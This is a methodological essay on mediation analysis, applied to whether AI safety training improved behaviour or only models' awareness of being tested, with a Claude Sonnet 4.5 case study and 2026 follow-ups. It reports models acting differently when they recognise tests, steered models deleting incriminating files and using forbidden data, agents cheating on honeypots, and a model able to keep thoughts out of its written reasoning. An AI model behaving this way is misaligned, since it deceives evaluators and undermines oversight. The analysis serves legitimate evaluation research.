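*Longitudinal Mediation Analysis Using Natural Effect Models* (Mittinty and Vansteelandt, 2019) lists four conditions that together let an analyst estimate direct and indirect effects without assuming a particular shape for the relations between the variables. In the table, C is everything the researchers recorded before training, ⊥ means "is independent of", and x and x* are the two values of X.

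| Condition | In symbols | Does randomising the training secure it? |
|---|---|---|
| No unmeasured common cause of training and behaviour | Y(x, m) ⊥ X, given C | Yes |
| No unmeasured common cause of intermediate and behaviour | Y(x, m) ⊥ M, given X = x and C | No |
| No unmeasured common cause of training and intermediate | M(x) ⊥ X, given C | Yes |
| No common cause of intermediate and behaviour that training affects | Y(x, m) ⊥ M(x*), given C | No |

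Researchers often call the assumption behind such lists sequential ignorability. Under this assumption, training is as good as randomised, and so is the level of the intermediate among runs with the same training and history. World B violates the condition that no unmeasured cause affects both the intermediate and the behaviour, because close reading made runs both cautious and safe.

Randomising the intermediate as well would remove those common causes. However, Miles (2022) points out in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* that researchers who set the intermediate themselves can no longer observe how the treatment changes it, which is one of the two paths they want to measure. They would need a separate experiment for each path.

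The last condition in the table is the most demanding. It is an independence between the behaviour of a trained run and the caution the same run would have had without training. No ordinary trial can observe both, so none can confirm or refute it. Miles adds that researchers can test whether treatment affects a known common cause, but cannot prevent that effect.

The data must also include some trained runs that are only as cautious as untrained ones, so that the developer can estimate how trained runs would behave with untrained levels of caution. If fine-tuning makes every trained run more cautious than every untrained run, the developer can make this estimate only by extending a fitted line beyond the data.

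### Why a common cause affected by training blocks the estimate

Suppose that training (X) changes how closely the model reads its instructions in a run (L), and that close reading affects both caution (M) and safe behaviour (Y). The literature calls L a recanting witness because it lies on a path in the indirect effect, X → L → M → Y, and on a path in the direct effect, X → L → Y.

If the developer does not adjust for L, L distorts the estimated effect of caution on behaviour. Comparing only runs with the same L removes that distortion, but also removes the part of the indirect effect that passes from L to M. In a linear model, the developer can avoid both problems by adjusting for L when estimating b but not when estimating a. This does not work in general, because Y(1, M(0)) requires two values of L for the same run. The run's behaviour depends on L(1), how closely it reads after training,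 but M(0) depends on L(0), how closely it would have read without training.

Steen and Vansteelandt write this out. The probability of a given behaviour under Y(1, M(0)) is a sum, over all values l, l′ and m, of the product

P(Y given X = 1, L = l, M = m) × P(M = m given X = 0, L = l′) × P(L(1) = l and L(0) = l′)

The developer can estimate the first factor from trained runs and the second from untrained runs. The third is the proportion of runs with each combination of L(1) and L(0). Trained runs show only L(1) and untrained runs show only L(0), so the data do not determine this proportion.

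A small invented example, in which caution and close reading are each either present or absent, shows how much can depend on it. Without training, a run is cautious if and only if it reads closely. Training makes every run cautious. A run behaves safely if it is cautious and reads closely. The developer knows these rules and finds that 40% of untrained runs and 60% of trained runs read closely. The same percentages behave safely, so the total effect of training is 20 percentage points.

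Under Y(1, M(0)), a run is safe only if it would read closely both with and without training. In world C, 40% of runs meet this condition, because training adds close reading to 20% of runs and removes it from none. In world D, no run meets it, because training adds close reading to the 60% that lacked it and removes it from the 40% that had it.

| | World C | World D |
|---|---|---|
| Safe without training, Y(0, M(0)) | 40% | 40% |
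| Safe with training, Y(1, M(1)) | 60% | 60% |
| Y(1, M(0)) | 40% | 0% |
| Indirect effect | 20 points | 60 points |
| Direct effect | 0 points | −40 points |

Worlds C and D produce identical observable data, but the effect through caution equals the total effect in world C and is three times the total effect in world D. Better measurement would not help, because the developer has already measured L perfectly. World D is far-fetched, and assuming that training never destroys close reading would rule it out. But that assumption is about individual runs, and the trial cannot test it.

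De Stavola and colleagues dealt with the problem by assuming that, for each girl, the effect of her mother's BMI on bingeing is the same whatever her own BMI. The direct effect then does not depend on the level at which M is held, so the analyst can hold M at one fixed value for everyone instead of at M(0), and no longer needs L(0). The data were compatible with this assumption, as the interaction between the mother's and the daughter's BMI was 0.014, with a standard error of 0.045. But that coefficient is an average, so it cannot show that the assumption holds for every girl. Under an alternative assumption, which allows this interaction but restricts how birth weight acts, the indirect effect was 0.194 and the share was 65%.

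The close agreement offers limited reassurance because the Avon data were an easy case. Birth weight hardly correlated with BMI at seven (−0.02), so the path from L to M was almost absent.

Unlike epidemiologists, developers can copy a run at wave 1, train one copy on careful conduct and the other on neutral text, and observe both L(1) and L(0) from the same starting point. Chance events during training will still differ between the copies. Developers can also try to construct Y(1, M(0)) by exchanging internal states between checkpoints.

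### Repeated measurement and growth curves

Measuring people more often shows the order of events, but Mittinty and Vansteelandt argue that with more frequent measurement it is "essentially guaranteed" that the intermediate and outcome share causes affected by the exposure. The intermediate and outcome at one wave usually influence both at the next, and the exposure has usually influenced those earlier values already.

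For example, suppose the developer wants to know from the panel of runs how caution at wave 3 (M₃) affects behaviour at wave 4 (Y₄). Caution at wave 2 persists to wave 3, and it also raises safe behaviour at wave 3, which persists to wave 4. Caution at wave 2 is therefore a common cause of M₃ and Y₄, and training changed it. Treating the whole history of caution as the intermediate removes this problem, but if the developer keeps training each run in response to how it behaved, earlier behaviour will still affect both later caution and later behaviour.

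Using fewer waves does not solve this. The panel with one measurement before training and one straight after contains no measured variable of this kind, but caution and other properties can still influence one another's development over the thousands of small steps in training.

A popular type of longitudinal model has the problem built in. A latent growth model describes each unit by a line, with an intercept for its starting level and a slope for its rate of change:

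Mₜ = I_M + S_M × t + error

Yₜ = I_Y + S_Y × t + error

The intercepts and slopes of the intermediate and the outcome are latent variables. In mediation studies, the exposure affects all four, and the intermediate's intercept and slope affect the outcome's. Sullivan, Gunzler and colleagues (2021), in *Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Latent Growth Curves*, found that models in the literature also let the outcome's intercept (I_Y) affect the intermediate's slope (S_M). This makes I_Y a common cause of S_M and the later outcome, and I_Y is itself affected by the exposure. A causal reading of the model's indirect effect assumes that there is no such common cause.

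Sullivan and colleagues remove the arrow from I_Y to S_M. They apply their version of the model to 3,507 people with multiple sclerosis to estimate how much walking speed explains the relation between disease type and depression. The indirect effect falls from 1.73 points on the depression questionnaire at the start to 1.34 after three years. The older method gives a single estimate of 0.40, which covers only the effect on the rate of change in depression.

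Deleting an arrow from a model does not remove the effect it represents. If patients who are depressed early on exercise less and then lose mobility faster, the condition still fails, and the model can no longer represent the reason. The example also adjusts for no background variables, and its equations let the later change in walking speed affect depression at the first visit, which puts the effect before its cause. For a randomised training intervention, a better remedy is to set time zero before training. The intervention then cannot have affected either intercept, and the developer can adjust for I_Y as an ordinary baseline variable.

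### Fine-tuning changes many properties at once

Training consists of steps called gradient updates. In each one, a program calculates which direction to change each trainable weight to reduce the error on the current examples, then adjusts all these weights together. The calculation includes no measure of caution, so if examples of careful conduct are also polite, well organised and attentive to instructions, the update may strengthen all these properties, along with others that nobody has named.

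Any of these properties could be a common cause affected by training if it influences both the intermediate and the behaviour. Close reading plausibly influences both, but a preference for short paragraphs probably does not, unless the developer measures caution with an AI judge that scores short paragraphs higher. Randomly assigning runs to training does not rule out such common causes, because the assigned training changes all these properties together.

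The weights are the most general candidate. Training changes them, and they determine both how cautious a run is and how it behaves. A developer cannot adjust for them in the usual way, because two runs with identical weights are equally cautious, leaving no difference in caution to compare. Regression across runs can therefore support a claim about an intermediate only under strong assumptions about how the rest of the model changes. Interventions on activations avoid this problem because they can change the intermediate while the weights stay fixed.

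### Asking for a different effect

One reply is to give up the full indirect effect and estimate only the path X → M → Y, leaving out X → L → M → Y. This is a path-specific effect:

Y(1, L(1), M(1, L(1))) − Y(1, L(1), M(0, L(1)))

The expression contains L(1) but not L(0), so it does not depend on the unknown combination of the two. In the linear model, the path-specific effect is a₀b.

The path-specific effect is sometimes the more useful quantity. In *Proximal Path-Specific Inference*, Bai, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss whether good prenatal care prevents premature birth by reducing pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure in pregnancy. Earlier analyses of American birth records found an indirect effect in the wrong direction, as if care increased the risk of premature birth through pre-eclampsia. One suggested explanation is that care persuades some women to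 stop smoking, and withdrawal symptoms then aggravate pre-eclampsia. A doctor would want to know the effect of care on pre-eclampsia apart from its effect on smoking, and the path-specific effect isolates this.

However, the path-specific effect depends on which other properties the developer has identified. Suppose training raises caution by 0.8, of which 0.4 comes through closer reading, and that b is 0.5. The full indirect effect is 0.4 and the path-specific effect is 0.2. If the developer then discovers that attention to users' feelings carries another 0.2 of the rise in caution, and excludes that route as well, the path-specific effect falls to 0.1. Training changes so many properties together that no list of them is obviously complete. Estimating the effect also still requires the untestable assumption that what happens under one treatment is independent of what happens under the other.

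For interventional effects, the analyst imagines giving each trained run a level of caution drawn at random from the distribution among untrained runs with the same baseline characteristics, rather than the level that run would have had without training. If G(1) and G(0) are random draws from the trained and untrained distributions, the interventional indirect effect is the average of Y(1, G(1)) − Y(1, G(0)). The draws depend only on the two distributions, so the analyst no longer needs to know which L(0) goes with which L(1).

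But the interventional indirect effect no longer measures mediation. Miles proves that it can differ from zero even when the treatment affects no individual's outcome through the intermediate. Suppose chance events during training split the runs into two equal groups. Training makes the first group cautious, but their behaviour does not depend on caution. The second group would behave safely if they were cautious, but training never makes them so. Training therefore changes no run's behaviour through caution, and the true indirect effect is zero for every run. Without training no run is cautious, and with training half are. Drawing each run's caution at random from the trained distribution makes half of the second group cautious, and therefore safer. They are a quarter of all runs, so the interventional indirect effect is 25 percentage points.

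VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, two statisticians whom Miles quotes, had foreseen such cases and called them "extremely unusual". Complete separation of the two groups probably is that rare, but Miles replies that anyone who wants to exclude it has to state the assumption that some individuals belong to both groups. Miles adds that, under this assumption, a non-zero interventional effect shows that mediation exists, but its sign can still be wrong, even when the mediated effect has the same direction in everyone it affects. The full interpretation is restored by assuming that treatment and intermediate do not interact on average within groups defined by M(0) and the baseline variables, but the analyst can then estimate the ordinary indirect effect anyway.

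Miles gives the example of HIV patients in Nigeria who took one of two drug combinations, and tests whether differences in how regularly they took their pills explained differences in treatment failure. The estimate was 0.14 percentage points and not statistically significant. Miles notes that even if this estimate were known to be exact, it would show only how the failure rate changes when someone changes the distribution of adherence, not that adherence mediated the effect for any patient. A developer could use such a figure to decide whether to adopt a method that raises caution across all runs. In terms of the four claims, the figure combines evidence that training changes caution with evidence that caution influences behaviour, but it doesn't establish that training changed behaviour through caution.

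### Allowing for common causes that nobody measured

Sensitivity analysis keeps the original effect and estimates how strong an unmeasured common cause would have to be to remove it. In the Avon study, De Stavola and colleagues removed childhood BMI from the equation for bingeing and correlated the residuals of the BMI and bingeing equations. The correlation was 0.324 (95% interval 0.287 to 0.361). If an unmeasured common cause produced all of this correlation, childhood BMI would have no effect on bingeing.

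They call this value very large. To produce it, a single common cause would need a correlation of about 0.57 with each of the two unexplained parts, since 0.57² is roughly 0.324. The mother's mental health, the better predictor of bingeing of the two background variables, correlated at 0.11 with bingeing and −0.02 with childhood BMI. An overlooked variable of the same sort is therefore an unlikely explanation. But these correlations are little evidence against earlier overeating, which could be related much more closely to both.

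The threshold also depends only on how strongly M and Y are associated after adjusting for the other variables, so it is 0.5 in both world A and world B. Readers can use sensitivity analysis to learn what they would have to believe to reject the result, but they need outside knowledge to decide whether to believe it.

Morelli, Faleh and Brandt (2025), in *RAPSEM*, propose a method for randomised trials that allows unmeasured common causes of a latent intermediate and a latent outcome. It uses the fact that a treatment often changes the intermediate more in some people than in others. Suppose training raises caution by 1.2 in runs that asked many questions at wave 1 and by 0.4 in the rest. If caution influences behaviour, training should improve behaviour more in the first group. Assuming that the direct effect is the same in both groups,

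total effect = direct effect + b × change in caution

If the total effects are 0.7 and 0.3, then b = (0.7 − 0.3)/(1.2 − 0.4) = 0.5 and the direct effect is 0.1, as in world A. In world B, both total effects would be 0.5 and b would be zero. Because assignment is random, a common cause such as close reading does not bias either total effect or the comparison between them. The full method also corrects for measurement error in the latent variables.

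The method replaces one strong assumption with another, that unmeasured variables do not alter the effect of the treatment or of the intermediate, though they may affect the outcome. In simulations, Morelli and colleagues found the estimates robust to violations of this assumption. They also found that the method's power depends on how much the treatment's effect on the intermediate varies. It needs more than 500 participants for reasonable power to detect medium to large effects, so a developer would need more than 500 separate training runs.

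Fine-tuning also poses a particular risk for this approach, because the runs that gain the most caution may simply be the ones that learn the most in general. If they also learn to read more closely, their behaviour will improve more even if caution has no effect, and the estimated effect of caution will wrongly include the difference.

Proxy-variable methods deal with a common cause that researchers can observe only through variables related to it, called proxies. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (Wu, Bai and Cui, 2026) uses two sets of proxies, Z and W, to estimate a path-specific effect when L itself is hidden. Among units with the same treatment and background, Z can be related to the intermediate and the outcome only through L. W can be related to the treatment, to Z and to the intermediate only through L. Any connection between Z and W therefore provides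 information about L. In place of the missing information about L, the method uses a function of W that varies with Z in the same way as the outcome does. Both sets must be detailed enough to reflect all the relevant variation in L. For example, if L has five categories, proxies with three values are too coarse.

In simulations with 1,000 units, this method's 95% intervals contained the true value 92% to 93% of the time. When Wu and colleagues treated the proxies as if they were L, the intervals contained it only 21% to 34% of the time. An analyst who simply adds an imperfect measure of a common cause to a regression can therefore be badly overconfident.

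Wu and colleagues' application shows how hard the conditions are to meet. They ask whether American pupils on a college-preparatory track later earn more because the track improves their test scores. The hidden common cause is a set of traits such as self-discipline. Lateness, absence and time spent on homework serve as Z, and suspensions, fights and arrests serve as W. The estimated effect on pay through test scores is $3.18 an hour when everything else is as it would be on the college track, and −$3.47 when everything else is as it would be on the general track. To explain the negative estimate, they suggest that higher ability without matching self-discipline may lead to conflict at work. But the method requires that homework have no direct effect on test scores, which is hard to believe.

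Bai and colleagues developed a companion method for cases where researchers have measured L but not some other variable that affects the treatment, L, the intermediate and the outcome. In the study of prenatal care, exposure to violence could be such a variable.

Developers could produce proxies more easily than most social scientists, for instance by writing two separate tests of close reading. The difficulty is that training must affect W only through L. Fine-tuning can change a test score by altering the style or length of a model's answers, without changing how closely the model reads. Wu and colleagues also require an observed intermediate and leave hidden ones to future research, so their method does not yet cover a persona or any other latent intermediate.

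## Claude Sonnet 4.5: did training improve behaviour or awareness of being tested?

AI companies describe a new model's training and safety tests in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model scored more than 50% better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, on an overall measure of misaligned behaviour. This measure covers helping people do harm and taking harmful actions on its own initiative. But in contrived scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that someone seemed to be testing it, and it rarely did anything harmful after saying so.

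Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If training increased this awareness, and the awareness makes the model behave well, part of the improvement may exist only in tests. In the notation used so far, X is the training, M is evaluation awareness and Y is misbehaviour in a test. The question is how much of the effect of X on Y is indirect, through M.

Two indicators of awareness gave different results. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that an early version of Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested far more often than earlier models did. But when the institute asked the models directly to tell tests from real use, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as the others. Anthropic concludes that the ability to recognise tests may have existed near the start of post-training (the stages after pretraining), and that later training made the recognition more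 prominent. M is therefore how prominent the recognition is while the model works, which may differ from how well the model can recognise a test when asked.

### Signs of recognition that grew

To see what training had changed, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on one checkpoint and used it to compare an early post-training checkpoint with the finished model. On tests of misalignment, several of the features whose activation rose most related to fakery or fiction. The feature labelled "fake or suspicious content" rose more than any other on two of the tests. Others responded to fictional entities, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety.

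One of those two tests used honeypots, scenarios that give the model a chance to misbehave when it appears to be unobserved. The team measured activations only on the honeypot prompts, before the model had written anything, so the increase cannot come from the model's own remarks about tests. The features barely changed on ordinary documents.

The team also exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4. For each possible next token, the researchers replaced the model's score with

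amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

Setting α to 0 gives Sonnet 4.5, and setting it to 1 doubles every difference from Sonnet 4. The amplified model described honeypots as tests more often than Sonnet 4.5 did, and often earlier in its answer. This confirms that the two models differ in this tendency, but it doesn't show which internal change is responsible.

Something related to recognising tests therefore changed, but exactly what is less certain. None of the four features is specifically about being tested, and a feature for fake or suspicious content could also respond to a real phishing email. The autoencoder rebuilt activations about equally well at different checkpoints, which is some evidence that each feature kept its meaning but doesn't guarantee it.

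Other properties changed at the same time. On the honeypots, the second-largest increase was in a feature for refusals and cautious language. A feature for "mystical", often harmful AI personas became less active, which Anthropic reads as a sign that the model's alignment really improved. Either of these could be a separate route from training to behaviour, or a common cause of test awareness and behaviour that is itself affected by training.

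### Turning the recognition down

The team next altered the suspected intermediate directly. They assembled 14 directions: the four features above, six more features found by other means, such as checking which were active when the model mentioned a test, and four directions from pairs of contrasting prompts. They computed one of these last four by subtracting the activations for a sentence announcing a real scenario from those for the same sentence announcing a fictional one. They then inhibited each of the 14 directions in turn by steering the model away from it at every token.

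On 100 honeypot prompts, the unaltered model mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Inhibiting any of the 14 directions made it mention being tested less often. Inhibiting some of them also raised the rate of misaligned actions, to 8–9% at most, but for most directions the rate was either 1–5% or zero. Ten randomly chosen features, inhibited at the same strength, reduced mentions of being tested by less and produced no misaligned actions.

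In one honeypot, the model works for a company that has been sharing proprietary techniques with students. A compliance scan is about to expose this, but the model can delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a record. The unaltered model refused, without mentioning a test. When researchers inhibited one direction, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. Anthropic takes this as suggestive evidence that awareness of being tested can affect behaviour even when the model doesn't express it. But the altered model also skipped the reasoning that usually accompanies such misbehaviour, and the researchers accept that steering may simply have made it reason less well.

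The random controls make it unlikely that just any disturbance would cause misbehaviour, but there were only ten. If a quarter of all features had this effect, ten random picks would include none of them about 6% of the time. The controls also matched the size of the features only. The team did not standardise the sizes of the four directions that came from prompts, so a large effect from one of those could partly reflect a larger disturbance.

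A second experiment used 50 longer scenarios in which another AI model played the user and controlled the environment. Inhibiting the "fake or suspicious content" feature, or the direction for fictional versus real scenarios, increased several kinds of misbehaviour, and the strongest effects were much larger than those for random features. The altered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not begin pursuing harmful aims of its own.

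### A share between none and three quarters

The share of the improvement due to awareness is easy to compute if Sonnet 4 stands in for the untrained model and the inhibited Sonnet 4.5 for Y(1, M(0)). The total effect on the honeypots is a fall from 11% to 0%. Inhibition reverses 8 or 9 of those 11 percentage points, so awareness seems to account for 73% to 82% of the improvement.

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5, highest rate under inhibition | Sonnet 4 | Naive share |
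|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% | about three quarters |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 0% | a few percent | over 40% | about a tenth |
| Financial crimes | 0% | 0% | – | none shown |

Anthropic concludes only that awareness accounts for "a portion, but not all" of the improvement on certain tests, and gives no such percentages. That caution is justified because each figure in the last column would change under other, equally reasonable choices.

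One such choice is to report the highest of 14 results. Suppose inhibiting any one of the 14 directions really raised misbehaviour to 5%. In independent samples of 100 prompts, the highest of the 14 observed rates would be about 9% on average. The researchers used the same 100 prompts each time, which probably makes the exaggeration smaller. If a direction gave a misbehaviour rate between 1% and 5%, the share would be between 9% and 45%. But inhibiting one direction may leave much of the model's awareness intact, in which case even the highest result could be too low.

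The rates are also uncertain because the samples are small. The 95% interval is roughly 5% to 16% for a rate of 9 in 100, and roughly 6% to 19% for 11 in 100. The honeypot results are therefore compatible with awareness accounting for the whole difference between the two models. On research sabotage, "a few percent" means between one and a few cases out of 50.

The strength of the steering is also arbitrary. The researchers chose it by trial and error, looking for the largest visible effects that left the model coherent. Steering this strong could push awareness far below M(0), its level without the training. The model would then misbehave more than the training had prevented by raising awareness.

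The comparison with Sonnet 4 has a separate problem, because the 11-point gap reflects every difference between the two models. The earlier checkpoint of Sonnet 4.5 is a closer control, but it rarely misbehaved. If its rate on the honeypots was, say, 3%, then inhibiting awareness in the finished model raises misbehaviour by 8 or 9 points after an improvement of only 3, which is a share of nearly 300%. Such a figure would suggest that steering reduced awareness well below its level at the earlier checkpoint.

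The team also inhibited the same directions in that earlier checkpoint. Misaligned actions rose more than in the finished model, in some cases above Sonnet 4's rate on the honeypots. Anthropic infers that later training also improved behaviour in ways that do not depend on awareness. This is the right kind of comparison because it aims to keep awareness low at both checkpoints and change only the training. But the same inhibition may not reduce awareness to the same level in both. In the earlier checkpoint, inhibiting almost any of the directions reduced mentions of tests to zero. The finished model started with stronger recognition of tests, so more of it may have remained after inhibition and kept the model's behaviour better.

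Finally, the share depends on the test. It is largest on the honeypots, which closely resemble scenarios that Anthropic used in training. Training on such scenarios could plausibly teach a model both to recognise them and to behave well in them. On the financial crimes test, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested only 10% of the time and still never misbehaved, with or without inhibition. This is some of the study's best evidence that the model's good behaviour does not always depend on recognising a test.

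### From growth and influence to responsibility

Anthropic makes one explicit claim about mediation. The "fake or suspicious content" feature became more active during training, and inhibiting it increases misbehaviour. The researchers conclude that its growth is "likely partially responsible" for the fall in misbehaviour on such tests. This is the a × b argument, since training raised M (the feature's activity) and M lowers Y (misbehaviour).

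In a linear model the conclusion would follow, provided that both steps concern the same intermediate and steering changes nothing else. It may not follow if awareness affects behaviour only below a threshold. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its awareness is below 2 on some scale. Awareness is 5 at the early checkpoint and 8 in the finished model, and steering subtracts 7, so the steered model has an awareness of 1 and misbehaves. Awareness grew and removing it causes misbehaviour, but the growth from 5 to 8 did not prevent any, because a finished model with an awareness of 5 would behave just as well.

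The researchers could address this by patching between checkpoints, as Asiaee did between small models. They would set the feature in the finished model to the value it had in the early checkpoint on the same prompt. Subtracting a fixed amount at every token only tests whether the model relies on the feature at all.

Some evidence suggests that the growth in awareness mattered. The earlier checkpoint misbehaved occasionally and was more sensitive to inhibition, as one would expect if it were closer to a threshold. But it misbehaved so rarely that the later growth in awareness could have prevented little misbehaviour, unless other changes in training were making behaviour worse.

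The team also looked for evidence in the natural variation between answers, without steering. They sampled ten answers to each of the 100 honeypot prompts from the earlier checkpoint, because the finished model mentioned tests so often that it gave too few answers that didn't. They then tested whether the four features that had grown could predict which answers were misaligned. Among answers that did not mention a test, the features predicted misalignment slightly better than chance. Predictions based on activations from the prompts alone were even weaker.

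The 1,000 answers provide only 100 distinct values of each feature for the analysis of prompts, because activations on a prompt are the same for all ten answers to it. An obviously artificial scenario may also offer a weaker temptation, in which case the features would predict good behaviour without causing it. Since all the answers come from one checkpoint, they are evidence only about whether M influences Y.

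### Directions that contain more than awareness

An inhibited direction might also contain something other than awareness. Anthropic raises this objection itself, imagining a direction that is the average of one for evaluation awareness and one for ethical behaviour. Let w and g be two such directions of length 1, at right angles to each other. The direction halfway between them is

v = (w + g)/√2

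Steering by −s along v moves the activations by −s/√2 along both w and g. The change along g alone could then increase misbehaviour, even if awareness had no influence on behaviour. Comparing with random features would not rule this out, because a random feature would rarely contain much of g.

The researchers reply that they cannot rule out such bundling but consider it less likely, because the contrasting prompts do not mention good or bad behaviour and the texts that activate the features do not seem to be about ethics. This is reasonable evidence about what the directions respond to, but weaker evidence about the effect of subtracting them, because a direction can affect later layers in ways that are not apparent from its most typical examples.

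The "fake or suspicious content" feature makes words such as "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious" more likely, and many honeypots tempt the model to commit fraud or hide evidence of it. Inhibiting the feature might therefore make the model less alert to wrongdoing instead of less aware of a test. The financial crimes results are some evidence against this, because inhibition caused no misbehaviour there.

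In one of the longer scenarios, the company had marked a set of user data as off limits. With this feature inhibited, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that using the data would violate the policy, and then used it anyway. Since it had recognised the rule, a loss of alertness to wrongdoing does not explain the violation. Believing that the data and the users were real would not by itself be a reason to break the rule either. Anthropic suggests that recognising a test may remind the model of its ethical principles, in which case inhibiting the feature removes the reminder. The experiment does not distinguish this from the bundling account, in which inhibition weakens the principles' influence directly.

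One way around the problem is to change what the model believes about its situation by telling it something, instead of altering its activations. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, using tests in which an AI agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate, but telling it what the evaluation was meant to measure changed the rate substantially, in a direction that depended on whether the stated purpose was correct.

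Recognising a test and deciding how to act in it are therefore separable, though a belief about the test's purpose may link them. This makes the Sonnet 4.5 experiments harder to interpret. The purpose of a honeypot is usually obvious, so a model that recognises one probably also knows which behaviour the testers want to see. Inhibiting the recognition would remove both, and the effect attributed to awareness might come mainly from knowing the purpose. Using prompts instead avoids subtracting an unknown mixture from the model's activations, but the model may not believe what it reads.

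### What carries over to deployment

Even an exact share would describe how the model behaves in tests, not how it behaves when the public uses it. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* treats this as a problem of external validity, which is whether a result holds outside the study that produced it. Training affects awareness in a test because the test contains something to recognise. If nothing in deployment looks staged, awareness will be low with or without the training, so M(1) and M(0) will be nearly equal there. The indirect effect then disappears, leaving only the direct effect.

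If the honeypot figures are taken at face value, misbehaviour fell from 11% to 0% in tests but would fall only to 8 or 9% in equivalent real situations. For research sabotage, nearly all of the improvement would remain. Both calculations assume that the real situation differs from the test only in how artificial it looks, and that steering produced the same awareness of being tested that the model would have in real use.

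Awareness may also be high in deployment at the moments that matter most, because a real chance to cover up a crime could seem as contrived as a honeypot. Anthropic considers it safer for a model to question an outlandish situation than to play along. That seems right for a model that refuses when it is suspicious, but a model that became careless when it thought nothing was real would be dangerous in the same situation.

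Early use of Sonnet 4.5 gives some direct evidence of how it behaves outside tests. Anthropic's staff used several checkpoints for ordinary engineering work while a monitoring model examined about a tenth of their actions. The checkpoints very rarely did something that weakened security, such as writing less secure code than intended, and in the cases the monitor caught they did not try to hide it. Anthropic saw no surprising differences between the model's behaviour in tests and in use. But ordinary programming offers few chances to destroy evidence, so we can't tell from this record how often the model would do so when it had the chance.

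Models can also do worse in tests than in similar real-world decisions, as Hsu and Arnesen found for all six models they studied. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for. For instance, an agent that mistakes a warning for a test of its persistence might continue when it should stop. If training strengthened this kind of test awareness, the indirect effect could make test results worse and hide a real improvement. Researchers therefore need to measure both the sign and the size of the bias for each kind of test.

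### The question in the system cards of 2026

Models released since Sonnet 4.5 show more evaluation awareness, and its influence on behaviour has varied. Inhibiting directions of the same kind made Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) behave slightly worse, and increased deception in Claude Opus 4.7 more than in earlier models. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than its predecessors and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. Anthropic described the effects on behaviour so far as "only modest".

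Internal measurements have meanwhile become more important. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that the model is among the company's most capable at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If a model can keep a thought out of its written reasoning, then its not mentioning a test is poor evidence that it hasn't recognised one.

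In November 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again a single model with different safeguards. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how the measurement for this model tries to separate recognising a test from being influenced by that recognition. An AI investigator with access to the model's internals examines each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 2 to 5 means the signs of awareness are weak or unconnected to anything the model does, and 6 or more means they connect to a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

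The 43% is a frequency, so it doesn't show whether awareness made the model's choices better or worse, or what the model would otherwise have done. The rise from 35% to 43% is evidence about path a, and the link to a choice is a judge's reading of path b. As Cheema objects, readers of the system card learn little or nothing about the direction or size of the effect on behaviour, so they can't tell how far to adjust their confidence in the test results.

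In an outside experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave models a programming honeypot on which they tend to cheat, with or without an opening line that described it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1 and from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2.

| | Without the line | With the line | Effect of the line |
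|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | −4 points |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | −27 points |
| Difference between models | −23 points | −46 points | |

The newer model therefore seems to respond much more strongly to being told about a test, which is the interaction h from the first section. The measured improvement between the two models doubles when the prompt mentions the test, so the share of the improvement that came through awareness can't be given as a single number. The line mentioning the test also contains a clue about what the benchmark measures, which may be why it worked when simply announcing a test to OpenAI's agents did not.

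The result comes from a few days' work on one honeypot, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also doesn't show how aware the models were of being tested when the honeypot lacked its opening line. But Fable 5.2 still cheated on a more ordinary benchmark task with exploitable flaws in its scoring. A developer who relied on the honeypot with its opening line would have expected much better behaviour on that task.

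## Does the intermediate come first? Reasoning traces and training checkpoints

An intermediate has to act before the behaviour it explains. Across the training snapshots of Sonnet 4.5, signs of test awareness grew and misbehaviour fell, but the snapshots did not show which change came first. Researchers have looked for the order on two time scales. Within one answer, a model may write that it is being tested and then refuse a request. Across training, a property may appear at one checkpoint and the behaviour at a later one.

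### Stated awareness within one answer

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer. If a model writes "this may be a test" and then refuses, it may have been going to refuse even before it wrote the remark.

A May 2026 study tested this on eight open-weight models, using four benchmarks of 500 items each that covered harmful requests, scenarios that reward misbehaviour, moral dilemmas and political statements. In one experiment, the researchers took reasoning that didn't mention being tested, inserted a sentence about being tested either at the start or about a third of the way through, and let the model continue. As a control, they inserted a reflective sentence unrelated to testing. In another experiment, they cut the reasoning just before its first mention of a test and had the model rewrite the rest until no mention remained. As a control, they had the model rewrite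 from just after the mention.

The effect size ω compares how two sets of answers are spread over the possible categories. Zero means no difference, and by convention 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium. Inserting the sentence a third of the way through had almost no effect on any benchmark (ω at most 0.06), and removing mentions of a test had little effect (at most 0.12). Inserting the sentence at the start had a larger effect. On political questions, it moved 11.3% of answers towards taking no side (ω = 0.27), compared with ω = 0.01 for the later insertion.

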